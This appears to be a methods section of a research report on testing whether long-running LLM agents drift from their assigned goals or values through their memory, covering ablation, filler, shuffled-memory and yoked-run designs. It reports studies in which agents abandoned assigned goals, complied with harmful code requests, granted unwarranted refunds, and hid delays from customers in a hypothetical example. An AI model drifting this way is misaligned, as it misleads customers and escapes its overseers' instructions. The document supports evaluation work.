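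The 20 seeds provide less evidence than 20 fully independent runs would. For each model, all 20 runs continued from the same profit phase, which the researchers resampled if it left less than 95% of the portfolio in profit stocks. The spread among the runs therefore reflects what happened after the switch, but not how much a different profit phase would have changed the result.

### What the ablations can support

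An ablation removes or replaces one component to see what it contributed. Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase in four ways.

| What stood in place of the agent's own profit phase | Suspected cause under test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One token, repeated to the same length | Distance from the instructions | Much less drift than after the real history, except for inaction in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
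| The real user messages, with random strings as the agent's replies and tool results | Imitation of earlier replies | More drift as the number of random replies grew |
| Another model's profit phase | How well the history keeps the goal in view | GPT-4o mini drifted less after Claude 3.5 Sonnet's history, and Sonnet drifted through actions after GPT-4o mini's |
| An emptied context, with the portfolio kept | A more complicated portfolio | No significant rise in drift with length |

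The control with an emptied context gives the clearest result. When the agent had the same portfolio and instructions but no history, drift no longer grew with the length of the profit phase, so something in the context caused the growth. The repeated-token control suggests that the context's length alone was not the main cause.

The evidence that imitation caused the drift is weaker. Arike and colleagues support this explanation with correlations, computed separately for each model, between drift after random replies and drift after the real history. Each correlation uses only five phase lengths, so it has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. Only one of the six they could compute did. Even a high correlation would prove little, because any two scores that rise with length will correlate. An agent that imitates random strings also stops using its tools, and the drift score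 counts the unspent budget as drift, so some of the measured drift may be a breakdown in the agent's behavior rather than a pull toward the old goal.

The differences between models' histories were usually not significant either. Arike and colleagues call the random-string result only suggestive, although they later describe imitation as the primary mechanism.

All four models date from 2024. Arike and colleagues advised against using the test to compare future models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet already had a near-perfect score.

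### Inherited drift in newer models

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading experiments with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 10 seeds. They changed the drift score to

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5 \times \frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}},$$

where $B_{\text{goal}}$ and $B_{\text{other}}$ are the amounts invested at step $t$ in stocks that fit the assigned goal and in stocks that don't. Unlike the original score, this one describes the current portfolio, so an agent that corrects itself can return to zero. An agent that invests nothing scores 0.5.

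Every newer model showed zero or near-zero drift under 30 steps of pressure. But when the models took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally made the drift worse. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. After a 32-step switching history from GPT-4o mini, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to it. The takeover under pressure always used the same GPT-4o mini run, so a different run could change the results.

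Menon and colleagues also tested agents on their own history. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, they rewrote its system prompt to demand low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version of Sonnet and the GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal. In both kinds of test, the weights and current instructions were fixed, and the history alone was enough to keep some agents pursuing the wrong goal.

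Two further results limit how far this generalizes. In a simulated emergency room, most models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini. In the trading task, some of the apparent drift came from an ambiguous prompt. GPT-5-mini followed its goal perfectly only when the prompt specified that the budget included the stocks it already held.

### A ladder of controls

The supplier's experimenters can test the same model with increasingly realistic contexts. Suppose they again take 100 samples per conflict, and the agent again scores 0.80 with its day-0 notes and 0.73 with its day-60 notes. They can use two intermediate controls to divide this 0.07 drop into parts.

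| What the agent reads before the test | Score | What the change from the row above reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Day-0 notes, with an otherwise empty context | 0.80 | |
| Day-0 notes and length-matched filler | 0.77 | The amount of text, and anything else this filler does |
| Day-0 notes and the notes of an agent that schedules machine repairs | 0.76 | Having a real work history of any kind |
| Its own day-60 notes | 0.73 | What this agent wrote down |

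Each change has a standard error of about 0.009. The two falls of 0.03 are clearly larger than sampling noise, but the fall of 0.01 is not. With 5 samples per conflict, the standard error would be 0.04 and none of the three falls would be detectable. The next section covers shuffled memory, which allows a finer comparison between the last two rows.

The day-0 notes stay in every row because they contain the house rules. The filler should match the length of the text the model reads during the test, which may be much shorter than the full stored memory, and should appear in the same position. If the real notes were compacted, the filler and the unrelated notes should be compacted in the same way. The unrelated notes should also come from an agent without obvious lapses, since the experiments on inherited drift show that a model can adopt another agent's behavior.

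### Filler changes behavior too

*When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?* (Jia and Li, 2026) compared memory designs for a language model that drives a simulated car. In 100 test drives, GPT-4o mini drove past a highway on-ramp as another vehicle merged.

| Added to the prompt | Share of drives without a collision |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.51 |
| Memories of earlier drives, two designs | 0.66 and 0.67 |
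| The car's own last few observations | 0.75 |
| Irrelevant filler, four versions | 0.59 to 0.80 |
| One 15-token instruction to drive defensively | 0.98 |

The best filler did significantly better than either design, and neither design was clearly better than the weaker fillers. Without the filler for comparison, the memories would seem to have taught the model something about handling merging traffic. Even their advantage over an empty prompt depended on which practice drives they came from. Jia and Li had first used the best of ten sets. On average across all ten, adding memories lowered the share by about 0.20.

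The filler contained no driving advice, yet it made the model brake earlier, which helps when another vehicle is merging. In a different driving test, however, Llama-3.3-70B had a perfect score without memory, and filler lowered it to about 0.60.

The choice of filler can reverse a conclusion. A memory design that scores 0.66 looks harmful compared with a filler control that scores 0.80 (a difference of $-0.14$), but helpful compared with one that scores 0.59 ($+0.07$). Even removing a remark that the filler was safe to ignore lowered the score by 0.05 with one kind of content and by 0.24 with another.

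The right length for the filler was also open to interpretation. One memory system used 1,037 tokens per decision, but the driving model itself received only about 320 of them. Filler matched to the full 1,037 tokens scored 0.80, while filler matched to the 320 tokens scored 0.73.

Filler can also affect one ability much more than another. In Serval's ledger task, the model lost count in all 20 runs when a block of irrelevant prose preceded each record, and in none without the block. The block had a much smaller effect on how the model processed the current record, and that effect was not distinguishable from zero. A shorter block listing the records already seen disrupted the counting even more, so length was not the only cause. Researchers therefore can't use the effect of length on a memory quiz to estimate its effect on a value score.

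The repeated token used as filler in the trading experiments warrants caution because a model may find it easy to ignore. More varied filler of the same length might have caused more drift.

The supplier's experimenters should use several fillers and report the score for each. *When Refusals Fail* describes four kinds: random tokens, long texts on unrelated subjects, texts related to the test's subject, and other tasks. Related text is the riskiest because it can contain hints or make a model more likely to refuse. Suppose the agent scores 0.79, 0.77 and 0.72 with three fillers. Its score of 0.73 with its own notes is within that range, so the experimenters have no good evidence that the content of the notes lowered the score.

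### When to leave the length effect in

Whether to subtract the length effect depends on what the supplier wants to know. The experimenters should subtract it if the question is whether the content of the agent's notes changed its priorities. But if the question is whether the agent is still fit to answer customers, the length effect should stay in the score, because the agent will still be reading its long notes when it answers them. Customers will get the behavior that scores 0.73, and correcting for the 0.03 drop due to filler would give a score of 0.76, which doesn't reflect that behavior.

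In this case the length effect also meets the first section's definition of value drift, since it persists for as long as the notes stay long. The effect of a long context within one working day does not meet that definition, because it disappears when the session ends. It still matters to a customer who writes in the afternoon, so some tests should take place late in a session.

Separating the effect of length from the effect of content is still useful for choosing a remedy. If length caused the change, shortening the notes may help even if all of them are harmless. If content caused it, someone has to find and correct the notes responsible.

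Subtraction also assumes that length and content have separate effects. This probably fails when an agent imitates its own earlier behavior, because one evasive email in its history may have little influence while fifty have a lot. Neither longer filler nor a short extract from the agent's history can reproduce that effect. The experimenters can check the assumption by testing the agent with its own notes and with unrelated notes, each at two lengths. If the gap in scores between the two kinds of notes widens as they get longer, the length effect can't be reduced to a single number, and the scores at the length used in deployment matter most to the supplier.

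## Removing, replacing and shuffling an agent's memory

In the ladder of controls, the supplier's agent scored 0.76 with another agent's notes and 0.73 with its own. Both sets were real work notes of the same length, so the last 0.03 drop probably comes from something this agent wrote. The cause could be a single note, a category of notes, the order of the notes, or mistakes the agent made when it summarized them. The experimenters can find out by changing one thing at a time in the memory of a copy of the agent and repeating the questions.

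### No memory, and memory frozen at day 0

Testing a copy of the agent with an empty memory shows whether the memory affects its behavior at all, and testing a copy with only the day-0 notes shows whether the notes added since then do. Neither test shows which property of the notes is responsible.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* compared an agent with and without its memory. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of software problems three times and distilled strategies from its attempts. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% without the strategies to 54.4% with them, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The memory clearly had an effect, but the strategies also made the prompt longer and filled it with text about getting code to work. A few pages of unrelated programming tips might also have lowered the refusal rate,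 and the comparison had no condition to test this.

The same study gave seven models records of past actions and the feedback those actions had earned. No model acted unsafely without the records, but with them GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in more than 60% of cases. Because the researchers wrote the records, this shows that such a memory can cause unsafe actions, but not how often an agent would write one.

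An empty memory can also change the question the agent is answering. If a conflict concerns a client the agent no longer knows, the agent may give a generic honest answer because it has no reason to do anything else.

### Neutral memory

A neutral memory keeps the number, format and length of the notes but removes the suspected content. It tests whether that content matters, rather than just having notes. Unlike random filler, it looks like a real memory.

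Dabas and colleagues built such pairs for their study of irrelevant personal memories. Each set had five or six anecdotes about the user. In one biased set, the user skims novels, and the task is to merge a large product catalog with a tool that offers a quick or a comprehensive check. The neutral anecdotes matched the biased ones in structure, format, length and detail, but showed no such trait. For each condition $c$ (neutral $n$ or biased $b$), the degradation rate is

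$$r_c = \frac{|D_c|}{|P^*|}, \qquad \Delta = r_b - r_n,$$

where $P^*$ is the set of critical tool settings and $D_c$ is the set of those that moved from their no-memory value to a worse one. The neutral rate is above zero partly because random sampling sometimes changes a setting, and the measure counts only changes for the worse. Subtracting it removes this noise along with the effect of having any memory. Across the eight models, the drift $\Delta$ ranged from 0.33 to 0.78.

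The two sets can still differ in unintended ways. Some biased memories shared words with the tool's options, such as "quick", so Dabas and colleagues gave each scenario the biased memories of another scenario with the same trait and no shared words. Drift fell from 0.742 to 0.632 in Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.430 to 0.177 in GPT-5.4. More than half of GPT-5.4's drift therefore depended on memories written for the specific task. The researchers had also refined the scenarios over several attempts to produce as much drift as possible, so the rates describe a worst case.

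Even harmless experience may affect an agent. *PATH-Bench* (2026) repeatedly tested coding agents on the same kind of task as they accumulated experience, and their performance declined even when most of that experience was helpful. The supplier's experimenters should therefore write several neutral memories, for example by replacing all notes about delays with notes about routine orders, and report the agent's score with each.

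### Removing one kind of entry

Removing a single category of memory entries keeps the rest of the agent's history and tests whether that category is necessary for the change. Neutral entries of the same length should replace it so that the memory doesn't also get shorter.

A result in *Your Agent May Misevolve* shows why this is useful. A simulated customer-service agent built on Qwen2.5-72B handled 100 rounds of requests, and the researchers tested it on 10 queries every 10 rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned to associate refunds with high ratings.

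This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one event shortly before the collapse, and the agent also handled other requests in those ten rounds. Two tests could support it. The first would replace the refund record in the round-60 memory. If that restored safe behavior, the record was necessary for the collapse. The second would add the record to the round-50 memory. If that caused the collapse, the record was also sufficient, given the earlier notes. Each test would need more than 10 queries, because with only 10, a single answer moves the score by 10 percentage points.

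A removal test can miss a cause when several notes have the same effect. If either of two notes is enough to make the agent hide delays, removing only one changes nothing, and both look harmless when tested separately. Dabas and colleagues found that even a small share of biased memories could cause nearly the maximum drift, so deleting half of the harmful notes might barely change the score.

What an agent learned from a memory may also survive elsewhere in the agent after that memory is deleted. *Experience Rot* (2026) studied agents that had used a tool before it changed. Between 60% and 73% of the memory files they wrote recorded the outdated usage, as did 92% of the notes that accompanied reusable scripts. Deleting the memory file would leave the scripts in place. Similarly, if experimenters delete a note written on day 20, a summary from day 40 can still contain what the agent concluded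 from it.

### Shuffled memory

Shuffling keeps every entry, so the memory's length and vocabulary stay the same, but it destroys an arrangement, such as the order of the notes in time or the link between each note and the customer it concerns.

*RoutePrism* (2026) distinguishes changing the storage order of independent records from reversing events in time. Reversing events can change the right answer. Suppose a client first asks to hear about every delay and later asks for monthly summaries only. If the two notes are reversed, an agent that writes about every delay is following what appears to be the client's latest request. Experimenters should therefore shuffle only notes that don't depend on each other, or leave the dates on them. They should also record which notes reach the model. If the program looks up notes by subject, a new storage order may leave the model's input unchanged, and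 experimenters then couldn't tell from an unchanged score whether order matters.

In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult*, Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) had six agents answer questions, each with its own passage of text. Two agents had the evidence, and the other four had irrelevant passages. Before revising its answer, each agent chose whose answer to read. Its memory held statistics on how useful each peer had been. After 40 questions, the agents began 40 new ones with an empty memory, their own memory, or a shuffled memory that matched the statistics to the wrong peers. The researchers repeated this 12 times with each of two models.

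They measured regret, the reward that agents missed by not always consulting the peer who proved most useful. With Qwen3-32B, regret was lower with the correct memory than with the shuffled one. The difference was 7.4% of the regret with no memory (95% confidence interval 2.5% to 12.3%). With Gemma-4-31B, the difference was estimated at 4.7%, but the interval included zero. They found no clear effect on the accuracy of the final answers with either model.

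Because of its design, the shuffle left 47 of the 144 records about evidence holders still pointing to an evidence holder. In 24 of these cases, the record was an evidence holder's record about itself, which the shuffle did not move. In the other 23, the shuffle reassigned a record about one evidence holder to the other. About a third of the useful guidance therefore survived, which probably made the difference between shuffled and correct memory look smaller.

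The other two thirds were misleading rather than absent. With Qwen3-32B, regret was almost identical with the shuffled memory and with no memory (53.30 and 53.31). The records may have had no net effect because the correct ones helped about as much as the wrong ones hurt.

The supplier's experimenters would face the same problem if they exchanged outcomes between customers. If 70% of the customers who heard about a delay cancelled, a random exchange would leave a note's outcome unchanged with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$, so most of the notes would still be true. The experimenters would do well to count the unchanged notes before running the test.

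### Obvious and subtle corruption

A model may also notice that someone has tampered with its notes. *Can an LLM dream?* (Zou, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 5.5, which rewrote a text memory each night from that day's conversations. Over ten simulated days, Zou corrupted up to 40% of the messages before each rewrite. Some runs inserted text from *Moby-Dick*, and others changed details to plausible but wrong ones or substituted messages from earlier days.

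| Corruption of 40% of messages | Share of messages with an answer that it changed | Questions answered correctly after ten nights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 76% |
| Random text | 40% | 76% |
| Altered details | 37% | 60% |

The random text did no measurable harm because the model recognized it as corrupted. In one run that Zou checked, the memory contained 112 notes marking content as corrupted and no text from *Moby-Dick*. The memory from a run with altered details contained only one such note. Even when an answer appeared in several messages and only some of them had altered details, the agent answered 40% of the questions correctly, compared with 75% without corruption.

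A crude shuffle can therefore fail without the score showing it. If the supplier's agent ignores notes that are obviously scrambled, the experimenters may conclude that the arrangement of the notes doesn't matter. A subtle shuffle avoids this but gives the agent false beliefs, and those may be what changes the score. Zou's results come from one model and three conversation histories, and that model could discard text during the nightly rewrite. A model that reads scrambled notes during a test has no rewrite step, though it may still ignore the notes.

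### Entries exchanged between agents

Swapping two agents' memories while keeping each agent's model and instructions tests whether a change in behavior depends on what is in memory. If both agents have the same frozen model and the same instructions, swapping everything is uninformative, because each agent then receives exactly the input the other had and must behave like it, apart from sampling noise. The swap is useful when the agents differ in some other way, or when the experimenter swaps only some entries.

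Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, used agents that differed in their instructions. Fifty agents, each with a fixed written persona and a memory it wrote itself, communicated on three simulated social platforms. The researchers saved copies and gave some of them another agent's persona or memory. How far such a transplant moves the recipient toward the donor can be written as

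$$m = \frac{S_{\text{transplant}} - S_{\text{recipient}}}{S_{\text{donor}} - S_{\text{recipient}}}.$$

Across 20 pairs, transplanting only the memory or only the persona moved the recipient's measured behavior about 60% of the way to the donor's, with the memory having a slightly larger effect. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so the effects overlap. One likely reason is that the donor wrote its memory while following its own persona, so the memory reflects some of that persona.

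The supplier's experimenters could add their agent's notes about cancelled orders to a fresh agent's day-0 memory. If the fresh agent's score falls, those notes are sufficient to cause a drop. Larger exchanges of memory work best between agents with the same job, because notes about unfamiliar clients may confuse the recipient, and the dates should match too. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026) replaced each agent's recorded reasoning with that of another agent from the same date and round. This broke the link between the reasoning and the agent but preserved the schedule.

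### Original records in place of summaries

Replacing the agent's summaries with the original records tests whether the agent changed because of the events or because of how it summarized them.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that rewriting memories can reduce an agent's performance even when the experience they are based on is correct. GPT-5.4 condensed correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles into lessons, having already solved all 19 without memory. It still solved every puzzle when it had processed all the solutions together, but when it updated the lessons after each puzzle, it solved only 52.6% after ten rounds. The solutions were the same, so the difference came from how the model rewrote them.

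The fall from 100% probably overstates the damage, because the test used puzzles the model had just solved, which left room mainly for worse results. In ten repeated runs on a broader set of 33 puzzles, the success rate was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after the first round of updates and 38.5% after the tenth. The tenth-round rate is still 20 percentage points below the rate without memory, with a standard deviation of about 5 points between runs. On three other benchmarks, agents that kept the raw records did about as well as agents that distilled lessons from them.

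However, original records are usually longer than summaries and give the agent its own old behavior to imitate. In *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), a larger model took over web-shopping tasks from a smaller one. It scored 62.1 with its own history but 28.7 with the smaller model's raw history. Summarizing that history raised the score to 37.0. If the supplier's agent does worse with original records, it may be imitating its old behavior, so the result wouldn't show that the summaries were accurate.

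The test requires the original records. Lam and colleagues compare an agent's memory with a reference ledger of true records by measuring the distance between their embeddings. That distance can miss the errors that matter most, because one wrong detail barely changes an embedding. In Zou's experiment, wrong details did more harm than whole passages of random text.

### What each explanation predicts

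The table uses the supplier's scores of 0.80 at the start, with the day-0 notes, and 0.73 with the day-60 notes. Each column assumes that one cause explains the whole drop and that the starting notes don't affect the score. All tests take place on day 60.

| What the agent reads | Service or scorer changed | Any large set of notes lowers the score | Notes about cancelled orders | Order of the notes | Errors in summaries |
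|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Day-0 notes | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Neutral notes of the same length | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Own notes, with those about cancellations replaced by neutral ones | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Own notes in shuffled order | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| A fresh agent's notes plus those about cancellations | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
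| Original records, cut to the same length | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

No two columns are the same, so the full set of tests can identify a single cause. Sometimes one test is enough, since only a change in the service or the scorer gives 0.73 with no memory, and only an effect of order gives 0.80 with shuffled notes. Other results leave several causes possible. For example, the neutral notes give 0.80 under three of the five explanations. Actual scores will often fall between these values because several causes contribute, and their combined effect may not equal the sum of their separate effects. Notes about cancellations might matter only when they come last, in which case either removing or shuffling them would restore the score.

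### Four conditions for a valid ablation

All these tests assume that the manipulation did what the experimenters intended. Son, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference*, describe how this assumption failed in their own work. Their system stored its reasoning on each question and could retrieve it for later ones. Four faults had made this memory look useful. After they corrected these faults, switching the memory on changed accuracy by $+0.015$, with a 95% confidence interval from $-0.011$ to $+0.046$. They draw a condition from each fault.

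1. **The component ran.** The system had been storing its reasoning, but nothing ever read it, so both arms of every earlier comparison had run without memory. Son and colleagues now count how often each component runs and require the count to be above zero. They also check that retrieval occurs with memory on and doesn't occur with memory off, because a store that nobody set up also returns nothing.
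2. **The runs were independent.** A repeated run could retrieve its own earlier answers. In one run, all 100 questions already had stored reasoning from before. On one dataset, scores rose with every repetition in all six groups of runs, which would happen by chance about 6 times in 10,000. Searching the store for the test questions before a run reveals the problem.
3. **Only one thing varied.** On one multiple-choice benchmark, memory seemed to raise accuracy by 37 percentage points. In fact, the researchers had fixed the parser, the code that reads the chosen letter out of an answer, in only one arm. With the same parser in both, the gain was 1 point. They recommend comparing the requests that the two arms send, which should differ in exactly one field.
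4. **The effect exceeded the noise floor.** Scores from repeated runs of the same configuration had standard deviations of about 0.05, so a single score could easily be off by 0.09 or 0.10. Every accuracy gain the researchers had planned to report was smaller than that.

Comparing requests does not show whether the two arms ran at different times. The arm with memory ran first in all eight comparisons. The system failed on 20 questions without memory and on 1 with it. Son and colleagues cannot tell whether the missing memory, the order or the time of day caused the extra failures. When they excluded every question that had failed in either arm, the estimated benefit of memory fell from 0.015 to 0.003.

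They kept another comparison out of the average because its questions overlapped with those in the others. In that comparison, an outage blocked 17 questions at the end of the arm without memory. Including the comparison in the average would have produced a statistically significant benefit of memory. Alternating which arm goes first, or interleaving the questions as described earlier, prevents such a fault from always hurting the same arm.

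The researchers fixed the second fault by clearing the stored reasoning between runs, which also reduced the standard deviations to 0.003 and 0.007. The supplier's experimenters can't clear the store this way, because they want to test the notes in it. They can get the same effect by deleting each test copy after use.

Even after the repairs, the lookup could return something for only 24% of the questions that Son and colleagues examined. The other questions served as a control because memory could not have affected them, and the measured effect on them was close to zero ($+0.009$, with an interval that included zero). The supplier's experimenters can use as a control any conflict for which the model receives identical notes in two conditions. If the scores on those conflicts differ between the two conditions by more than sampling noise, something other than the notes has changed.

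The noise floor for shuffled or neutral memories has to include the variation between different shuffles or different neutral memories. The standard error of about 0.009 covers only a single shuffle or a single neutral memory. Suppose the agent scores 0.73 with its notes in their original order, and between 0.72 and 0.77 across five shuffles of the same notes. A single shuffle that scored 0.76 would then be weak evidence that the original order had lowered the agent's score.

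## Yoked and replayed runs

An agent's choices partly determine the events it later encounters. If the supplier's agent tells a customer about a delay and the customer cancels, the cancellation enters the agent's notes because it disclosed the delay. A yoked run receives the events that another run's choices produced, but has no control over them. If both runs drift equally, the events are enough to explain the drift. If only the run that made the choices drifts, its control over the events probably contributed.

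### The original experiment with dogs

The design comes from research on animal learning. In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, Seligman and Maier (1967) strapped 16 dogs into a hammock and gave each 64 electric shocks. Eight dogs could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. The other eight, the yoked dogs, received shocks of the same average length, but their panels did nothing. A third group of eight received no shocks at this stage. A day later, every dog had ten trials in a box where it could escape a shock by jumping over a barrier.

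| Group | Mean failures to escape, out of 10 | Dogs that failed at least 9 times |
|---|---|---|
| Could end the earlier shocks | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| Yoked | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
| No earlier shocks | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

Seligman and Maier concluded that the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did would end a shock, and called this learned helplessness. Dogs that could end the shocks did about as well as a third group that had received none, so the lack of control seems to have harmed the yoked dogs.

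### Church's objection

The psychologist Russell Church argued in 1964 that yoking can produce a difference even when control has no effect. *Bias in Avoidance-Yoked Eyelid Conditioning Comparisons* (Cormier, 1974) tested this argument on a simpler task, in which subjects could avoid something unpleasant, such as a puff of air, by blinking after a signal. Each failure to blink brings another puff, and subjects learn to blink from the puffs. Slow learners with control therefore get more puffs than fast ones, while a yoked subject gets as many as its partner does, regardless of how many it needs.

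Suppose half of all animals need 10 puffs to learn and half need 30. Every animal with control gets puffs until it has learned, and its yoked partner gets the same number. In a quarter of random pairs, a slow animal is yoked to a fast one, so it gets only 10 puffs and doesn't learn. In another quarter, a fast animal is yoked to a slow one and gets 20 more puffs than it needs, which doesn't help it. So all the animals with control learn, but only 75% of the yoked ones do. Testing more pairs would only measure this spurious gap more precisely.

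Cormier ran three experiments with 228 rabbits. In one, he matched partners before pairing them, and in another, he yoked animals to themselves. He concluded that the difference between the groups in this task came from the bias.

Maier and Seligman (1976) replied in a later review, *Learned Helplessness*, that the objection doesn't apply to their experiments because the yoked group is the one under study and the other groups are the controls. But renaming the groups doesn't remove the mismatch. In the 1967 experiment, each shock to a yoked dog lasted as long as the average shock on that trial among the dogs with control. The dogs with control set the length of their own shocks, while the yoked dogs got shocks whose lengths weren't fitted to any of them individually. This mismatch seems unlikely to explain a difference of six dogs to none, though the design alone can't rule it out.

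### What exact copies repair

Two copies of a model with the same notes start out identical, so neither learns more slowly. This removes the individual differences behind Church's objection. The copies still write different text from the first session on because their outputs are sampled randomly. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, argues that random draws, unlike individual differences, don't systematically favor either copy. Their effect on the average should therefore shrink over many pairs.

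In a long agent run, that argument holds only at the start. By day 10 the copies have different notes, and each new event is still a response to what the first agent did. For example, a customer's reply to the first agent's email fits that agent's notes better than its twin's. Church's problem therefore returns during the run, because the copies' histories now differ. Running more pairs doesn't average this out, because the events fit the agent with control better in every pair.

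### The Prior Action Control study

Schulz used yoked copies to study plasticity, the speed at which a model learns from further training. The training changed the models' weights, unlike anything that happens to the supplier's agent. The model, Qwen3-0.6B, played a game with two turns and answered A or B at each. Schulz first taught it to answer "B, then A". Copies of it then trained on 512 further rounds under different rules:

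- **Contingent copies** earned a reward with probability 0.9 after "B, then A" and 0.1 after any other sequence.
- **Yoked copies** received the reward that their twin had received in the same round, whatever they answered.
- **Reference copies** did no reward learning. They only practiced a second game, which all the other copies practiced too.

The contingent and yoked copies also paid a cost of 0.2 for starting with B, which stood for the effort of pressing the panel. Afterward, Schulz kept only the weights and trained each copy on a version of the game with new symbols, separately for each of the four possible target sequences. If $R_k$ is a copy's expected reward minus cost after $k$ training updates, its gain is

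$$G = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k \in \{1,2,4,8,16,32\}} R_k - R_0.$$

Subtracting $R_0$ prevents a head start from counting as learning. In the first eight pairs, the contingent copies gained an average of 4.02 percentage points more than their twins (95% confidence interval 2.76 to 5.16), and they gained more in every pair. The advantage was 3.02 points across eight newly trained starting models and 3.90 points across four larger ones. Both kinds of copy reached the same level after 16 updates, so control affected only how fast they learned.

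This advantage could mean that having control helped one copy or that lacking it harmed the other. Comparing both with the reference copies distinguishes these explanations. Schulz tested all three kinds of copy on the eight new starting models.

| Comparison | Difference in gain, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contingent minus yoked | 3.24 | 2.38 to 4.09 |
| Contingent minus reference | 3.81 | 3.29 to 4.34 |
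| Yoked minus reference | 0.56 | −0.22 to 1.50 |

The yoked copies learned about as fast as the reference copies, so the copies with control did better mostly because control helped them, not because lacking it harmed the yoked copies. The dogs showed the reverse pattern. However, the yoked copies had also learned to avoid the penalty, and a small benefit from that could hide a small harm from lacking control.

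Control also changed what the copies practiced. In the first eight pairs, the contingent copies answered "B, then A" in 4,039 of 4,096 rounds, while the yoked copies did so in 634. When Schulz trained further copies on the contingent copies' answers without the rewards, they gained 3.35 points more than the reference copies, so practice alone reproduced most of the 3.81-point benefit.

A second experiment removed this difference. Both copies in each of 16 pairs trained on the same prewritten answers, in the same order, with two rewards in every eight rounds. For one copy the rewards always followed "B, then A", and for the other they fell on rounds chosen without regard to the answers. The first copy learned a new three-step task faster in all 16 pairs, by 8.67 points on average (7.71 to 9.45). It also started 2.92 points ahead, and Schulz acknowledges that a head start can affect how fast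 performance rises. It is also unclear whether the rewards have to depend on the answers, or whether any training that pushes consistently in one direction would have the same effect.

The advantage could not be predicted from the models' answers. In the first experiment, the contingent copies began behind their twins on two of the four targets and still learned faster. A linear approximation of how each copy would respond to training, computed from the copy's weights, predicted advantages of 3.08 to 5.39 points, and the observed advantages were 3.27 to 5.39 points.

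These findings concern weight updates and learning speed in small models that play button games, and are not evidence that control changes how a model weighs honesty or caution. The supplier's agent has fixed weights, so control can affect it only through the text it reads. A drift study can still use the reference copies and the prewritten answers.

### A yoked drift experiment

The supplier's experimenters could proceed as follows:

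1. They run a lead agent for 60 days and save every message it receives, every action and result, and every note.
2. They start a twin with the same model, instructions and day-0 notes. Each day it receives the messages and results from the lead's day. It drafts replies and writes its own notes, but the program never sends the replies.
3. They start a third agent in the same way and give it the events from a different lead's 60 days.
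4. On day 60, they put the 40 conflicts to copies of all three agents and to a reference with only the day-0 notes, in interleaved order.

Giving the twin the lead's finished notes can measure only the noise floor, not an effect of control, although it looks simpler. The same is true of fully swapping memories between identical agents. The test is more informative if the experimenters change who acted in the notes, so that "I told the customer" becomes "a colleague told the customer".

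The scores below assume 100 samples per conflict.

| Contrast | Scores | What a difference reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Reference and twin | 0.80 and 0.77 | Receiving these events and taking notes on them, including the length of the notes |
| Twin and lead | 0.77 and 0.73 | Having produced the events, and any mismatch between the events and the twin's own replies and notes |
| Twin and third agent | 0.77 and 0.77 | These particular events, compared with another 60 days of the same work |
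| Lead and a copy with the lead's notes | 0.73 and 0.73 | Only sampling noise |

Here the events account for 0.03 of the 0.07 fall, and control or mismatch accounts for the other 0.04. Both differences are well above sampling noise, but the lead and its twin could also have diverged by chance, so the experimenters need several sets of runs.

The third agent is worth running because an agent's particular history can matter. In a preliminary study for *PATH-Bench*, giving agents the same tasks in a different order changed which agents ranked highest. The study tested ability, but an agent's values could also depend on its history.

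### Paired replay

In paired replay, experimenters feed the same recorded events to two agents and change one thing for one of them. *AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026) replayed the recorded messages of ten users, 23 steps each, to investment-advice agents built on seven models. At each step, the agent looked up market data and news, recommended a few stocks and updated a short memory of the user's risk tolerance, goals, constraints and latest recommendations. The agent received correct data in one session and, in the other, false data that made risky stocks look safe and safe ones risky.

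False data can affect an agent's current recommendation directly, or a later recommendation through the agent's memory. To separate these effects, Wu and colleagues overwrote the memory of a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent at every step with the memory from one of two sessions.

| Data at this step | Memory | Distance from the clean session's recommendations | Steps with a stock too risky for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
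| Correct | Clean session | 0 | 78.3% |
| False | Clean session | 0.314 | 94.8% |
| Correct | False-data session | 0.186 | 83.0% |
| False | False-data session | 0.384 | 92.6% |

The false current data alone raised the share of steps with an unsuitable stock by 16.5 percentage points, compared with 4.7 points for the altered memory alone.

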